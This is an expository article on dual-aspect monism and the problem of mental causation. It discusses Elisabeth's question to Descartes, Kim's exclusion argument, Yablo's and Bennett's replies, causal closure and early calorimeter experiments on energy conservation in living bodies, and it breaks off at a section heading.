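# Dual-aspect monism and mental causation

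## What dual-aspect theories say and why interaction troubles them

Dual-aspect monism holds that mind and matter are two aspects of one underlying reality, and that neither aspect reduces to the other. Philosophers usually trace it to Baruch Spinoza in the seventeenth century. Like several related theories, it aims to include conscious experience in nature without adding souls to the physical world or treating experience as nothing more than brain activity. Any such theory must explain mental causation, the influence that mental states have, or appear to have, on what the body does.

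Suppose a woman with a headache takes an aspirin. She would explain that her head hurt, that she wanted the pain to stop and that she expected the tablet to help. A physiologist could give a different account, in which neurons fire, signals travel down the spinal cord and out along the motor nerves, the muscles of her arm contract, and her hand closes on the tablet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) describes this kind of chain, saying that muscles contract when they receive neural impulses, which come from other neurons or from the sense organs. The physiologist need not mention pain, yet no link in the account seems to be missing.

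Her own explanation seems perfectly good too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes a similar case, in which a sprained ankle sends someone to the freezer for an ice pack, and notes that everyday life and scientific practice both take this sort of causation for granted. The two accounts are hard to fit together. The pain may have helped to move the hand, or it may only have accompanied the neural events that did.

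### Elisabeth's question

The modern form of the problem goes back to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are two kinds of substance, or things that can exist on their own. In his view, minds think but do not take up space, while bodies take up space but do not think. He also believed, as most people do, that each acts on the other. In May 1643, Elisabeth of Bohemia (1618–1680) asked him how they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Elisabeth, Princess of Bohemia* says that her surviving philosophical writings consist of her letters to him.

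In *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017), Jonathan Bennett's modernised text of the letters, Elisabeth reasons that how a thing moves depends on how much it is pushed, the manner of the push, and the surface and shape of whatever pushes it. Pushing requires contact, and surface and shape require extension. A soul as Descartes conceived it has no extension and cannot touch anything, so it seems to have no means of moving a body. Descartes replied that we have a separate basic notion of the union of soul and body, and that we go wrong when we model it on one body pushing another. He compared it to the way people readily imagine a rock's weight driving the rock downwards without touching it. Elisabeth was not persuaded, because Descartes himself thought this picture of weight was mistaken, and a mistake about rocks could hardly show how souls work. She wrote in June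 that she would find it easier to grant matter and extension to the soul than to grant that an immaterial thing could move a body.

The worry about interaction does not depend on causes having to touch their effects, which physics no longer requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental causation gives a version based on pairing souls with bodies. If two exactly similar souls supposedly move two bodies, position in space cannot determine which soul moves which body, because souls have no position, and neither can the souls' own qualities, because the souls are alike.

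Positing a single substance seems to remove all of these problems. If the headache and the brain event are not two things, no influence has to cross a gap between them, and no pairing needs an explanation. Descartes came close to this idea. In his letter of 28 June 1643, he remarked that people who rely only on their senses regard soul and body as a single thing. He also wrote that the human mind cannot clearly conceive of their distinctness and their union at the same time, because it would have to think of them both as two things and as one. Descartes still held that soul and body are two things, whereas monists hold that there is only one but disagree about what it is.

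### How the theories describe a headache

In *Dual-aspect monism*, Benovsky explains the dual-aspect view using his own shoulder pain. His shoulder hurts as he types, and he imagines a futuristic scanner that shows the corresponding brain activity on his screen. He seems to have access to two things, the pain he feels and the brain processes he watches, but he proposes that these are two aspects of one pain and that neither is the reality behind the other. Likewise, the person who has the pain is not a mind, a brain or a union of the two. Benovsky coins the word "phental" for a thing whose nature is both physical and mental.

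The notion of an aspect remains hard to explain. Benovsky insists that an aspect is not a property. On his view, being in pain is a property of the person, and that property itself has a mental and a physical aspect. To mention an aspect is to describe how the thing is or how it appears, which he admits falls well short of a definition. He also leaves open whether the two aspects belong to the nature of the thing or are only the ways in which a thing of unknown nature appears to us.

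Neutral monism is the view that the basic elements of the world are neither mental nor physical, and that minds and bodies are made of them. Its classic defenders were Ernst Mach, William James and Bertrand Russell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutral Monism* (2005), neutral monists accept the distinction between mental and physical but draw it between groups of elements. The elements that constitute a brain are thoughts and feelings when grouped one way, and atoms and neurons when grouped another. An element of the woman's headache has no painful side on its own, and it belongs to a headache because of its role among her other sensations, memories and wishes.

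Russellian monism starts from the claim that physics describes what mass and charge do, such as how they dispose objects to move towards or away from one another, but leaves open what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* gives the example of a ball, whose round shape accounts for its disposition to roll. A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would behave, and the roundness is its categorical ground, the non-dispositional property that gives the ball that disposition. Russellian monists hold that the basic physical dispositions also have grounds, and that these grounds either are experiences or help to constitute them. If they are experiences, the theory is a form of panpsychism, the view that some form of experience is present in the basic constituents of the world. The headache is then part of what the matter in the woman's brain is like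 in itself, while the physiologist describes what that matter does.

Property dualism holds that only physical things exist, but that some of them have mental properties distinct from all their physical ones. The headache is a brain event that also has the property of hurting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that a physical duplicate of the woman could in principle lack that property and so have no inner life. Property dualism is close to dual-aspect monism, but Benovsky distinguishes the two views by what has the properties. Property dualists attribute the properties to a brain, which is physical, whereas he attributes them to a person, which is no more physical than mental.

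Identity physicalists hold that the hurting is a neural property and nothing extra, and that "pain" and the neurologist's term reflect different ways of thinking about it. Epiphenomenalism is the view that experiences have no physical effects. It is more about what experience does than what it is, and philosophers usually combine it with some form of dualism. On this view, the woman's neurons cause both the hurting and the movement of her arm, and the hurting contributes nothing to the movement. T. H. Huxley, who held this view, compared mental events to a steam whistle that adds nothing to the work of the locomotive.

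| View | What is basic | What the headache is |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-aspect monism | One reality with a mental and a physical side | One event that she feels and that a scanner could show |
| Neutral monism | Elements that are neither mental nor physical | A group of such elements in a mental arrangement |
| Russellian monism | The inner nature behind what physics describes | Experience that this inner nature constitutes |
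| Property dualism | Physical things, some with irreducible mental properties | A brain event with the further property of hurting |
| Identity physicalism | Physical things and physical properties | A brain event, under another name |
| Epiphenomenalism | Usually the physical, with experience as its product | An effect of the brain event, with no physical effects |

The rows can overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Russellian monism lists physicalist, idealist, neutral and even dualist versions, which differ in what they take the hidden grounds to be.

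### Both sides or neither

In classifying theories, the main difference between dual-aspect and neutral monism is whether the basic thing has both mental and physical sides or neither, but authors do not keep to this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on neutral monism lists five meanings of "neutral", including "intrinsically neither mental nor physical" and "intrinsically both". Under the "both" meaning, neutral monism is hard to distinguish from the dual-aspect theory.

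Usage is correspondingly mixed. Benovsky suspects that his disagreement with Russell on this point may be only terminological. *Psychophysical neutrality and its descendants* (Atmanspacher, 2024) includes a neutral domain in its definition of dual-aspect monism. It counts James and Russell as dual-aspect monists of a "compositional" type, who build mind and matter out of neutral elements, and contrasts them with a "decompositional" type, after Spinoza, on which an undivided whole splits into the two. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mach, James and Russell all resisted a dual-aspect interpretation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories of consciousness, gives "dual aspect monism" as another name for neutral monism.

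Some of this is carelessness, but dual-aspect monism is also hard to separate from nearby views. In *Aspects in Dual-Aspect Monism and Panpsychism*, Le Bihan argues against Benovsky that if the aspects are mere appearances of something unknown, the theory collapses into neutral monism. If the aspects are properties, the theory may collapse into property dualism. An author's account of what the basic thing is like is a safer guide than the label.

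The distinction can also affect which causal relations a theory allows. The Brains Blog's *Neutral Monism* claims that neutral monism permits causation between the mental and the physical, while the double-aspect theory does not. Neutral monists hold that some things are simply mental and others simply physical, so things of one kind can act on things of the other. In the double-aspect theory, the same item can be described both ways, and having two descriptions does not make an item act on itself.

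Finally, theories differ over priority. One thing has priority over another when the second exists, or is as it is, because of the first. Benovsky gives neither the mental nor the physical aspect priority over the other, and holds that both depend on the one thing that has them. Atmanspacher puts the neutral first and holds that mind and matter arise from it. Panpsychist Russellian monists put the mental first because they hold that experience grounds the dispositions that physics describes. Physicalists put the physical first, as do dualists who think brain events produce experiences. In the aspirin case, these theories disagree about whether the head hurts because of what the neurons do, the neurons have their powers because of something experiential, or neither is true.

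### Three questions about the aspirin

Talk of mental causation runs together three questions, and a theory may answer one of them while leaving the others untouched.

- The interaction question: does one aspect of the headache act on the other?
- The efficacy question: does the underlying thing, the headache as a whole event, cause the woman's hand to move?
- The relevance question: does it do so in virtue of its mental aspect, that is, because it hurts?

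The terms "efficacy" and "relevance" follow the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which illustrates the difference with a sneeze. Alice sneezes and Bob catches her cold. Her sneeze was both a loud noise and an emission of a virus. Because the noise and the emission were one event, the loud noise caused Bob's cold. But its loudness was irrelevant, since a silent sneeze with the same virus would have made Bob just as ill.

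More than one feature can be relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental causation gives the example of a paperweight falling into soft clay. The paperweight's shape accounts for the shape of the dent and its mass for the depth, while its colour accounts for neither. The idea of relevance doesn't limit it to a single feature, let alone a physical one.

Dual-aspect monism answers the interaction question by denying that the felt side and the neural side interact. Benovsky writes that because both belong to one thing, no causation takes place between them, and "the mental causation issue does not even arise". Atmanspacher likewise counts it a benefit of the view that it explains why mental and physical states are correlated "without any direct causal interaction". Both replies answer Elisabeth well, but they concern the two sides of a single event. Something about the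 headache also caused a later event, the woman's taking the aspirin. The efficacy question is still easy to answer, because the headache has a physical side and physical events of that sort move hands. The relevance question is harder, because Benovsky's argument leaves open that the hurting was as irrelevant to the hand's movement as the loudness of the sneeze was to Bob's cold. In that case, there would be one substance and no mysterious interaction, but the woman would still be wrong to think that she took the aspirin because it hurt.

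If her head had not hurt, she would presumably have left the drawer shut. This is some evidence that the hurting moved her hand, though weaker than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fire that melts a piece of wax. Fires give off smoke as reliably as heat, so it may well be true that the wax would not have melted without the smoke, even though only the heat melted it. Likewise, if hurting and neural activity always occur together, the same dependence would hold between the hurting and the movement of her hand whether or not the hurting caused it.

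Identity physicalists avoid the difficulty because, if the hurting is the neural property, one is causally relevant whenever the other is. Dual-aspect monists cannot say this, since they deny that either aspect reduces to the other. Another response is to reject the question of relevance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson held that events cause what they cause however we describe them, so asking whether an event had its effect in virtue of being mental is like asking whether it had that effect in virtue of being described in English or in German. His critics replied that this misses the point, because everyone in the dispute already agrees that the event was a cause and disagrees only about which of its features made the difference. Dual-aspect monists cannot easily use Davidson's reply if they take the two aspects to be real sides of a thing rather than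 two vocabularies for it. They must show that the hurting matters to what the hand does even though the neurons seem to suffice, which the exclusion argument is meant to prove impossible.

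## How to state the conflict between mental and physical causes

The best-known form of the exclusion argument comes from Jaegwon Kim. Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, traces it to work that Norman Malcolm published in 1968 and Kim refined through the 1980s and 1990s. Kim's main target was nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend wholly on physical ones without being identical to them. But the argument also threatens any view that denies that hurting is a neural property, including dual-aspect monism. Applied to the aspirin, the argument runs as follows.

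1. Distinctness: the woman's pain is not identical to any physical cause of her hand's movement.
2. Closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and her hand's movement is such an event.
3. Exclusion: no effect has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, except in cases of overdetermination.
4. No systematic overdetermination: what people do because of pain does not regularly have two separate causes, each sufficient alone.
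5. Therefore, her pain did not cause her hand to move.

By closure, some physical event, presumably the firing of certain neurons, was sufficient to move her hand. Suppose that her pain also caused the movement. Since the neural firing was sufficient without the pain, the pain must have been a second sufficient cause, and by distinctness it was not identical to the first. By exclusion, the movement was overdetermined. The same reasoning applies whenever pain makes someone wince or go to the dentist, so overdetermination would be systematic, which contradicts the fourth premise.

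Closure alone does not produce this result, because it requires a sufficient physical cause for the movement but leaves open whether the movement also has a mental cause. Bennett notes that starting from the stronger claim that physical events have only physical causes would be a mistake. She also thinks little changes if physical events only fix the probability of what follows, so chance in physics does not by itself let the pain be a cause. The usual support for closure is that physicists and physiologists have not needed to add mental causes to their explanations.

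Bennett prefers to present the problem as a set of claims that appear inconsistent: the four premises, plus the claim that mental events sometimes have physical effects in virtue of their mental properties. Solving it means showing that one of the claims is false or that they are compatible after all. A solution need not explain how pain moves anything. Bennett compares the mental to a worker who may have all the right skills but finds no job openings. A philosopher could therefore answer the exclusion argument without giving any reason to think that hurting causes anything.

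Some philosophers suspect that the argument proves too much. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether it would make all causation above the level of fundamental physics an illusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some find this encouraging, since we readily accept geological and biological causes. The comparison is less reassuring for dual-aspect monists, because they hold that the feeling of pain is more than the neural activity, whereas a landslide is plausibly nothing more than moving rock and soil.

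### Why two gunmen are a poor model

In the standard example of overdetermination, two gunmen fire at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. This example makes the fourth premise look obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the complaint that if a brain and a soul both moved the body, every action would involve an "intolerable coincidence" of two independent processes producing the same effect.

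A headache and its neural activity are not like the two gunmen. Either gunman could have fired without the other, but pains do not seem to come and go independently of brains. The pain also has no path of its own to the arm, as each bullet has to the victim. Kim made this point himself in a passage reproduced in the blog post *quote of day* (2011). He thought it highly implausible that a belief and a desire could act directly on the arm muscles, as if by telekinesis. If they move the arm at all, they must do so through the physical process.

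This affects how to word the exclusion principle. *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2* quotes Kim's 1996 version, which allows an event only one sufficient cause, but it also contains a version that rules out more than one "complete, independent cause". The word "independent" makes the principle hard to deny but keeps it from applying to the headache, while the version without that word does apply but needs a defence. *The Exclusion Problem Reconsidered* (2023) presses Kim on why physical causes should exclude irreducible mental ones at all.

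It is not enough to say that the pain and the neural activity are closely related. Bennett finds it unsatisfactory to insist that two causes are distinct and then simply assert that they do not compete. She also does not think a different theory of causation would settle the matter. If causes work by transferring energy, a second cause may seem to supply energy the effect does not need. Some philosophers reply that effects merely depend on their causes, with nothing passing between them. But they must still explain how a headache and its neural activity differ from two shots in a firing squad, each of which would have killed the victim alone. Bennett argues that only the relation between the causes can explain this difference.

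### One event with two aspects

Dual-aspect monists have a quick reply to the argument in its original form. The headache is one event with a physical aspect, so it can be the sufficient physical cause that closure requires, and there is no second event for it to exclude.

Critics can then ask which properties of that single event are relevant to its effects. Suppose someone throws a red brick through a window. The red thing and the heavy thing are the same brick, so they are not competing causes of the break. But the brick breaks the window because of its mass and speed, and its redness is irrelevant. A blue brick would have done the same damage, while a red sponge would have bounced off.

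The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a test for such cases. A feature is relevant only if the effect would not have occurred without it, the effect would have occurred with it, and the feature does not merely accompany another that does the real work. The brick's redness fails at once. The hurting may well meet the first two conditions, but it could still fail the third, as the smoke does when a fire melts wax. For a theory with one event and two aspects, the exclusion argument becomes:

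1. The hurting and the neural activity are distinct aspects of the headache.
2. The neural aspect is enough for the headache to move her hand.
3. If one aspect of an event is enough for an effect, the event does not also cause that effect in virtue of a distinct aspect, except in cases of overdetermination.
4. Such overdetermination is not systematic.
5. Therefore, the headache did not move her hand in virtue of hurting.

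Two aspects of one thing can overdetermine an effect. A brick might be both heavy enough to smash a pane and hot enough to crack it. But it would be strange if every action that people explain by their experiences were overdetermined in this way.

The second premise is stronger than ordinary closure, which requires only that the cause be a physical event. The premise also requires that the event be sufficient in virtue of its physical side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests adding this clause when the dispute is about properties. A dual-aspect monist could accept closure for events and reject the stronger version, but would then have to explain why a physiologist can apparently trace the whole causal route to the hand without mentioning pain.

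Other theories that merge the mental and physical causes but keep two sides also raise the question of which side is responsible for the effect. Davidson's critics asked it about his events, and Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, asks it about the properties that Russellian monists posit. It can arise even for theories that identify mental with physical properties. *Power for the Mental as Such* describes the worry that a property both mental and physical would have a "dual nature", so that one could ask which nature was responsible for the effect. Benovsky faces this worry directly because he gives the property of being in pain both a mental and a physical aspect.

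### Scarlet and red

Stephen Yablo argues that two distinct properties can both be causally relevant to the same effect. Coleman (2025), in *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship*, retells Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, who pecks at a scarlet patch. The patch's being scarlet was enough to make her peck. No one would infer that its being red made no difference, although red and scarlet are different properties. Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates, because being scarlet is a specific way of being red. Yablo proposes that, in the same sense, having certain neurons fire is a specific way of being in pain.

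Yablo also argues that the less specific property can be the better candidate for the cause. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, he says that one candidate "screens off" another if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. He wants causes to be proportional to their effects, with enough detail to produce them and no more. If the woman had had the same headache with a slightly different pattern of firing, she would presumably still have taken the aspirin, so the pain screens off the exact pattern and is more proportional to what she did. Coleman makes a similar point about Sophie the pigeon. She responds to what scarlet shares with other reds, so the redness of the patch arguably matters most.

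But not every determinable is relevant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that red and green traffic lights are both coloured, yet drivers stop at one and go at the other, so being coloured explains neither response. Proportionality deals with this case, because being coloured is not specific enough to make anyone stop. The comparison between pains and colours faces other objections, however. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the mental-physical relation breaks the rules of determination, such as the rules that determinates of one determinable must be incompatible, as scarlet and crimson are, and that no property can be a determinate of more than one determinable. In *Determination and mental causation* (1997), Worley argues that Yablo's solution fails on two common accounts of the mental, token identity and dispositional theories.

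Yablo's model compares hurting and neural activity to red and scarlet, and red is just scarlet with some detail left out. The main trouble for dual-aspect monists is that hurting would then be a more general description of the physical side, which they deny. The model would suit a theory on which the neural aspect is a way of hurting, but it does not suit dual-aspect monism, because neither aspect contains the other.

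Sydney Shoemaker makes a related proposal about causal powers, which are what a property enables its bearer to do. He holds that a mental property has a subset of the powers of the physical property that realises it, so the two share powers instead of competing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a ten-pound brick that crushes a statue. An eight-pound part of the brick still contributes to the crushing. Gillett and Rives object that if the physical property produces the whole effect, a mental property that shares some of its powers adds nothing. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, compares this strategy with a related one and argues that its advantages come with greater drawbacks. A dual-aspect monist who adopted Shoemaker's proposal would also have to show that the headache has the shared powers because it hurts.

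### Bennett's test for overdetermination

Bennett's own reply leaves open what properties and powers are. She asks what would have happened if each cause had occurred without the other. For the aspirin, this gives two statements:

- Pain alone: if the pain had occurred without the neural activity, her hand would still have moved.
- Neurons alone: if the neural activity had occurred without the pain, her hand would still have moved.

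On Bennett's view, the movement is overdetermined only if both statements are true and neither is trivially true. A statement is trivially true when its "if" clause describes something impossible. The gunmen meet the condition, because either shot would have killed without the other. If two people can move a car only by pushing together, both statements are false. If the two causes are one event under two names, both statements are trivially true, because an event cannot occur without itself.

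Martin Jones put a difficult case to Bennett. A reluctant gunman shoots at the victim only if he sees that his partner has fired; otherwise he fires into the air. Both bullets strike at once, yet if the reluctant gunman had fired without his partner, the victim would have lived. Bennett replies that the relevant cause is his firing at the victim, not his firing in general, and that firing at the victim would have been fatal alone.

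Whether the headache passes the test depends on what is possible. Something is metaphysically possible if it could have been the case, and nomologically possible if it could be the case given the actual laws of nature. Physicalists typically hold that if all the physical facts and laws were the same and nothing were added, the mental facts could not have been different, even if other laws were. Dualists allow that the mental facts could have been different, because they take the link between brain and pain to be a further law that might not have held.

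Bennett argues that physicalists can avoid overdetermination because the neurons-alone statement is either trivial or false, depending on what "the neural activity" covers. If it covers everything in the woman's brain and surroundings that guarantees pain, it could not have occurred without the pain, and the statement is trivial. If it covers only a few cells, they could have fired without pain, for instance in a dish. But cells in a dish are not connected to an arm, so her hand would not have moved and the statement is false.

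Dualists cannot give either answer. On their view, the smallest change that removes the pain leaves the cells in place and breaks the law linking them to pain, just this once. Everything physical stays the same, so by closure her hand still moves, and the neurons-alone statement is nontrivially true. Dualists also think that pain could occur without those cells, and if they call pain a sufficient cause, they can hardly deny that it would then move her hand. Both statements are therefore true, and Bennett concludes that dualists must give up closure, accept overdetermination like that of the gunmen, or deny that pain moves hands.

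A dual-aspect monist could use the physicalist's answers if the neural aspect, in its full setting, could not have existed without the hurting. The tie between the two aspects has to be metaphysically necessary. Belonging to one thing is not enough, since a brick's mass and redness do too and the brick could have had either without the other. A law of nature joining the aspects is not enough either. Bennett says she would let even dualists use her solution if they could make sense of a metaphysically necessary tie, though she doubts that genuinely distinct properties could have one. Anyone who accepts the tie also gives up a familiar argument against physicalism, which assumes that a physical duplicate of the woman could feel nothing. Such a duplicate would be impossible, and the dual-aspect monist would have to explain why it seems possible.

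Even if the headache's mental and physical aspects were necessarily connected, that would not show that the pain was causally relevant to the hand's movement. Every closed figure with three straight sides must have three corners, but a machine that counts corners responds to the corners, not the sides. The test can rule out overdetermination in the headache case without settling which aspect caused the hand to move.

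### What each answer gives up

Answers to the exclusion argument differ in where they break the reasoning.

| Type of answer | What it gives up | What follows for the aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Identity physicalism | Distinctness | The hurting is the neural property that moved her hand |
| Interactionism | Closure | The neurons would not have been enough without the pain |
| Accepting overdetermination | No systematic overdetermination | The pain and the neurons were each enough |
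| Yablo's and Bennett's replies | Exclusion | Both were enough, but they did not compete |
| Davidson's reply | The idea that events act in virtue of aspects | The headache moved her hand, and no further question arises |
| Separate mental and physical chains | The claim that pain moves hands | The pain has only mental effects |
| Epiphenomenalism | The claim that pain moves hands | The pain accompanied the movement but did not cause it |

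Dual-aspect monists could take several of these routes, and so could Russellian monists, depending on how they relate experience to the physical dispositions. Four checks help judge any such proposal.

1. Does the felt quality itself make a difference? The headache must move the woman's hand because it hurts. It is not enough that something which hurts moves her hand, or that the hurting always accompanies whatever does.
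2. Is the physical account left complete? If the neurons would not have been enough, the proposal conflicts with closure and its defenders should say where physiologists would find the gap. If they keep closure, they should say whether they mean that a physical event suffices or that its physical aspect does.
3. Does the proposal cover human experience? Baysan (2024), in *Does Panpsychism Explain Mental Causation?*, argues that giving experiences in basic particles a causal role does not automatically give one to ours. The woman took the aspirin because of her own headache, not because of what an electron in her brain might feel.
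4. Could a dualist or physicalist say the same thing? Baysan argues that where panpsychists do explain human mental causation, rival theories can offer similar explanations. If a property dualist could add the same necessary tie between neurons and pain, for example, the claim that both are aspects of one thing would not be what solved the problem.

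## Deciding whether physical causes are enough

The exclusion argument depends on closure, and philosophers who accept closure usually say that science supports it. But they use "closure" for several different principles, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

### Three versions of closure

In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, Papineau (2005) states the principle that if a physical effect has a sufficient immediate cause, it has a sufficient immediate physical cause. The word "sufficient" rules out a neural event that moves the woman's hand only with the help of something non-physical. "Immediate" rules out a chain in which her neurons cause a non-physical pain and the pain then moves her hand. The "if" clause allows for events that happen partly by chance and so have no sufficient cause.

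Three principles go by the name of closure:

- Closure: every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- Strong closure: no physical event has a non-physical cause.
- Probabilistic closure: earlier physical circumstances fix the chance of every physical event.

Authors move easily between these versions of closure. Gabbani (2013) quotes Kim's remark that tracing the causes of a physical event will never take you "outside the physical domain", which sounds like strong closure. Gabbani also quotes a softer principle from Barbara Montero that amounts to the first version. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* points out that Papineau has used the same name for the first and third versions.

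Bennett is right to warn against starting from strong closure. Evidence that neurons are enough to move a hand doesn't show that nothing else contributes, so anyone who believes in mental causes can reasonably refuse to accept strong closure. The exclusion argument therefore starts from the first version, which says only that physical causes are enough.

The first version is too weak if chance plays a part in the brain. Suppose it is a matter of chance whether a certain nerve cell in the woman's brain releases its chemical signal. The release then has no sufficient cause, so closure does not apply to it, and her pain could make it more likely. The argument needs probabilistic closure to rule this out. Neither principle has to hold everywhere, since one restricted to events inside human bodies would serve just as well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental causation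 notes.

The word "physical" needs a definition too. Carl Hempel observed that present physics is probably incomplete and that nobody knows what a finished physics would include. Papineau's simplest answer is to count as physical anything that is not essentially mental or biological. Closure then implies that we could identify whatever moves the woman's hand without using mental terms. A headache with two aspects can meet this condition, because a neurologist could pick it out by its pattern of neural firing.

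### How scientists came to accept closure

Papineau treats closure as a scientific discovery that came late. Descartes believed that the total quantity of motion in the world, mass multiplied by speed, never changes. Since speed has no direction, a soul could steer particles in the brain without altering the total. Leibniz replaced this law with the conservation of kinetic energy and of momentum, which includes direction. He also held that bodies change their motion only when other bodies strike them, which left souls no way to steer anything. He concluded that minds do not act on bodies, and that God had arranged for the two to correspond.

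Isaac Newton's physics made room for mental causes again. Newton allowed forces such as gravity to act without impact, and his laws did not limit the number of kinds of force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), early Newtonians posited mental and vital forces alongside magnetism and gravity. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists came to accept that the sum of kinetic and potential energy stays constant. This restricted mental forces without ruling them out, because a mental force could store energy and release it later. The phrase "nervous energy" is a relic of the belief that mental processes do this. But mental forces now had to follow strict laws and could not arise spontaneously, since nothing would ensure that a spontaneous force gave back the energy it took up.

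Papineau thinks the most important evidence against mental forces came from physiology. Twentieth-century researchers learned a great deal about nerve cells and their chemistry, and found nothing that required forces unknown outside living bodies. By the middle of the century, most scientists had stopped believing in special mental forces. Philosophers began publishing arguments for physicalism in the 1950s, and Papineau takes this timing as a sign that the arguments were motivated by closure. The Brains Blog's *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, an admiring notice of his 2001 article, describes the history as quick and occasionally speculative.

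### Measuring the energy of dogs and people

Physiologists had already tested whether energy conservation holds in living bodies. They used a calorimeter, a chamber that measures the heat given off inside it. If an animal gets its energy only from the food and tissue it burns, the heat it gives off should match the energy those materials release. There would be a surplus of heat if a mind added energy and a deficit if it absorbed energy.

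Max Rubner built a calorimeter at Marburg that measured the heat a dog produced in twenty-four hours. An attached respiration apparatus let him work out how much protein and fat the dog had burned, and he had already established how much heat a gram of each yields. Lusk tabulates the results Rubner published in 1894 in *The Elements Of The Science Of Nutrition*. They cover 45 days on which the animals starved or ate fat, meat or both. Over all 45 days, the measured heat differed from the calculated heat by 0.3 per cent. Single runs agreed less closely, and in one two-day fast the measured heat was about 3 per cent below the calculated heat.

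W. O. Atwater and E. B. Rosa then built a calorimeter for people at Wesleyan University in Connecticut. Sherman's *Calorimeter Experiments* describes the later form that Atwater developed with F. G. Benedict. It was an airtight copper room about seven feet long, four feet wide and six and a half feet high, with a folding bed, a chair and a table. Cold water running through a pipe near the ceiling carried away most of the heat, and the experimenters calculated how much from the flow of water and its rise in temperature. They also counted the heat that left in water vapour, and checked the walls for leaks every four minutes, day and night.

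In *A New Respiration Calorimeter and Experiments on the Conservation of Energy*, Atwater and Rosa first tested their chamber with an electric heater and with burning alcohol. They then measured a man at rest for four days. His food contained 2,717 kilocalories a day, and they subtracted the energy he excreted or stored as fat. They also measured a man pedaling a stationary bicycle connected to a dynamo.

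| Experiment | Expected heat (kcal) | Measured heat (kcal) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubner: dogs, total for 45 days | 17,406 | 17,353 | −0.3% |
| Atwater and Rosa: electric heater, one run | 1,253 | 1,251 | −0.2% |
| Atwater and Rosa: man at rest, per day | 2,275 | 2,310 | +1.5% |
| Atwater and Rosa: man cycling, per day | 3,830 | 3,726 | −2.7% |

The resting man gave off slightly more energy than expected and the cyclist slightly less, which looks more like experimental error than a steady contribution from the mind. Atwater and Rosa thought their results came reasonably close to demonstrating that energy is conserved in the human body, but did not call the demonstration complete. They could not tell how far errors had cancelled out. Later work narrowed the gap between expected and measured energy. According to *Wilbur Olin Atwater (1844-1907)*, Atwater completed more than 500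 energy-balance experiments before his death, and he and his colleagues accounted for almost all the heat.

Accounting for almost all of the energy doesn't rule out a mental influence. The resting man's surplus of 35 kilocalories a day comes to about 1.7 watts, and a human brain uses roughly 20. A mental influence that changed whether a few nerve cells fired would need far less energy than the calorimeter could detect.

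The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits C. D. Broad with suggesting in 1925 that a soul could redistribute energy in the brain while leaving the total unchanged. A magnetic field offers a partial model, since it can bend an electron's path without changing its speed. The electron's momentum does change, however, and physicists hold that momentum is conserved too, so Broad's suggestion does not get around every conservation law. A calorimeter still could not detect the redistribution. If the woman with the headache had taken her aspirin inside Atwater's chamber, her energy intake and output would have balanced whether or not her pain had steered the signals to her hand.

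### Whether conservation laws support closure

It is hard to find an experimentally confirmed conservation law that rules out influence from a non-physical mind, though many philosophers have thought that conservation laws do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Edward Averill and B. F. Keating examined several candidates in 1981 and found none that was both confirmed and incompatible with such influence. Physicists have good evidence that energy stays constant in a system that nothing outside acts on. A dualist can accept this and reply that a brain is not such a system, because a mind acts on it. To exclude the mind, the law would have to state that the energy of physical things stays constant whatever else exists, and no experiment has tested that.

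Dualists can make a similar reply using the modern derivation of the law. Physicists derive the conservation of energy from the fact that the laws governing a system do not change over time. If a mind altered a brain's behaviour at particular moments, this condition would fail in that brain, and the derivation would not apply. Using the law to show that minds never intervene therefore seems to assume the conclusion.

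Others think this dismisses the law too quickly. Montero argued in 2006 that energy conservation has nothing to do with physicalism, but Koksvik, in *Conservation of Energy Is Relevant to Physicalism*, replies that she reconstructed the argument badly, and offers a version meant to capture why so many people see a conflict. Even if the law is relevant, it may not be decisive, and *In Defence of Interactionism* defends the influence of experience on the body against the objection from energy conservation. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* treats the conservation arguments as discredited and contends that arguments from closure are no better. Masi (2025), in *The Interaction Problem and Mental Causation*, describes the dispute as unresolved and tries to avoid it by proposing a mental influence that involves no exchange of energy.

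What the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the no-gap argument is a better case for closure than the argument from conservation. Physicists and physiologists have not needed mental causes so far. Their explanations still have gaps, but their past success makes it unlikely that mental causes will fill them.

This argument is inductive, and critics have attacked it. Lynne Rudder Baker holds that if closure threatens our ordinary explanations, which routinely mention beliefs and pains, we should give up closure. Robin Hendry thinks that in some cases in chemistry, a whole molecule influences its parts in ways that physics does not account for. Baker's argument shows at most that closure has a drawback, and Hendry's examples would need to extend from molecules to brains. A more serious limitation is that nobody has recorded every relevant event between a headache and a reaching hand.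 Still, any difference the pain makes that the physical account omits must occur in some cell, and the cells that physiologists have studied behave as ordinary chemistry predicts. Closure in the human body is a well-supported generalisation that further work could overturn.

### Chance in the brain

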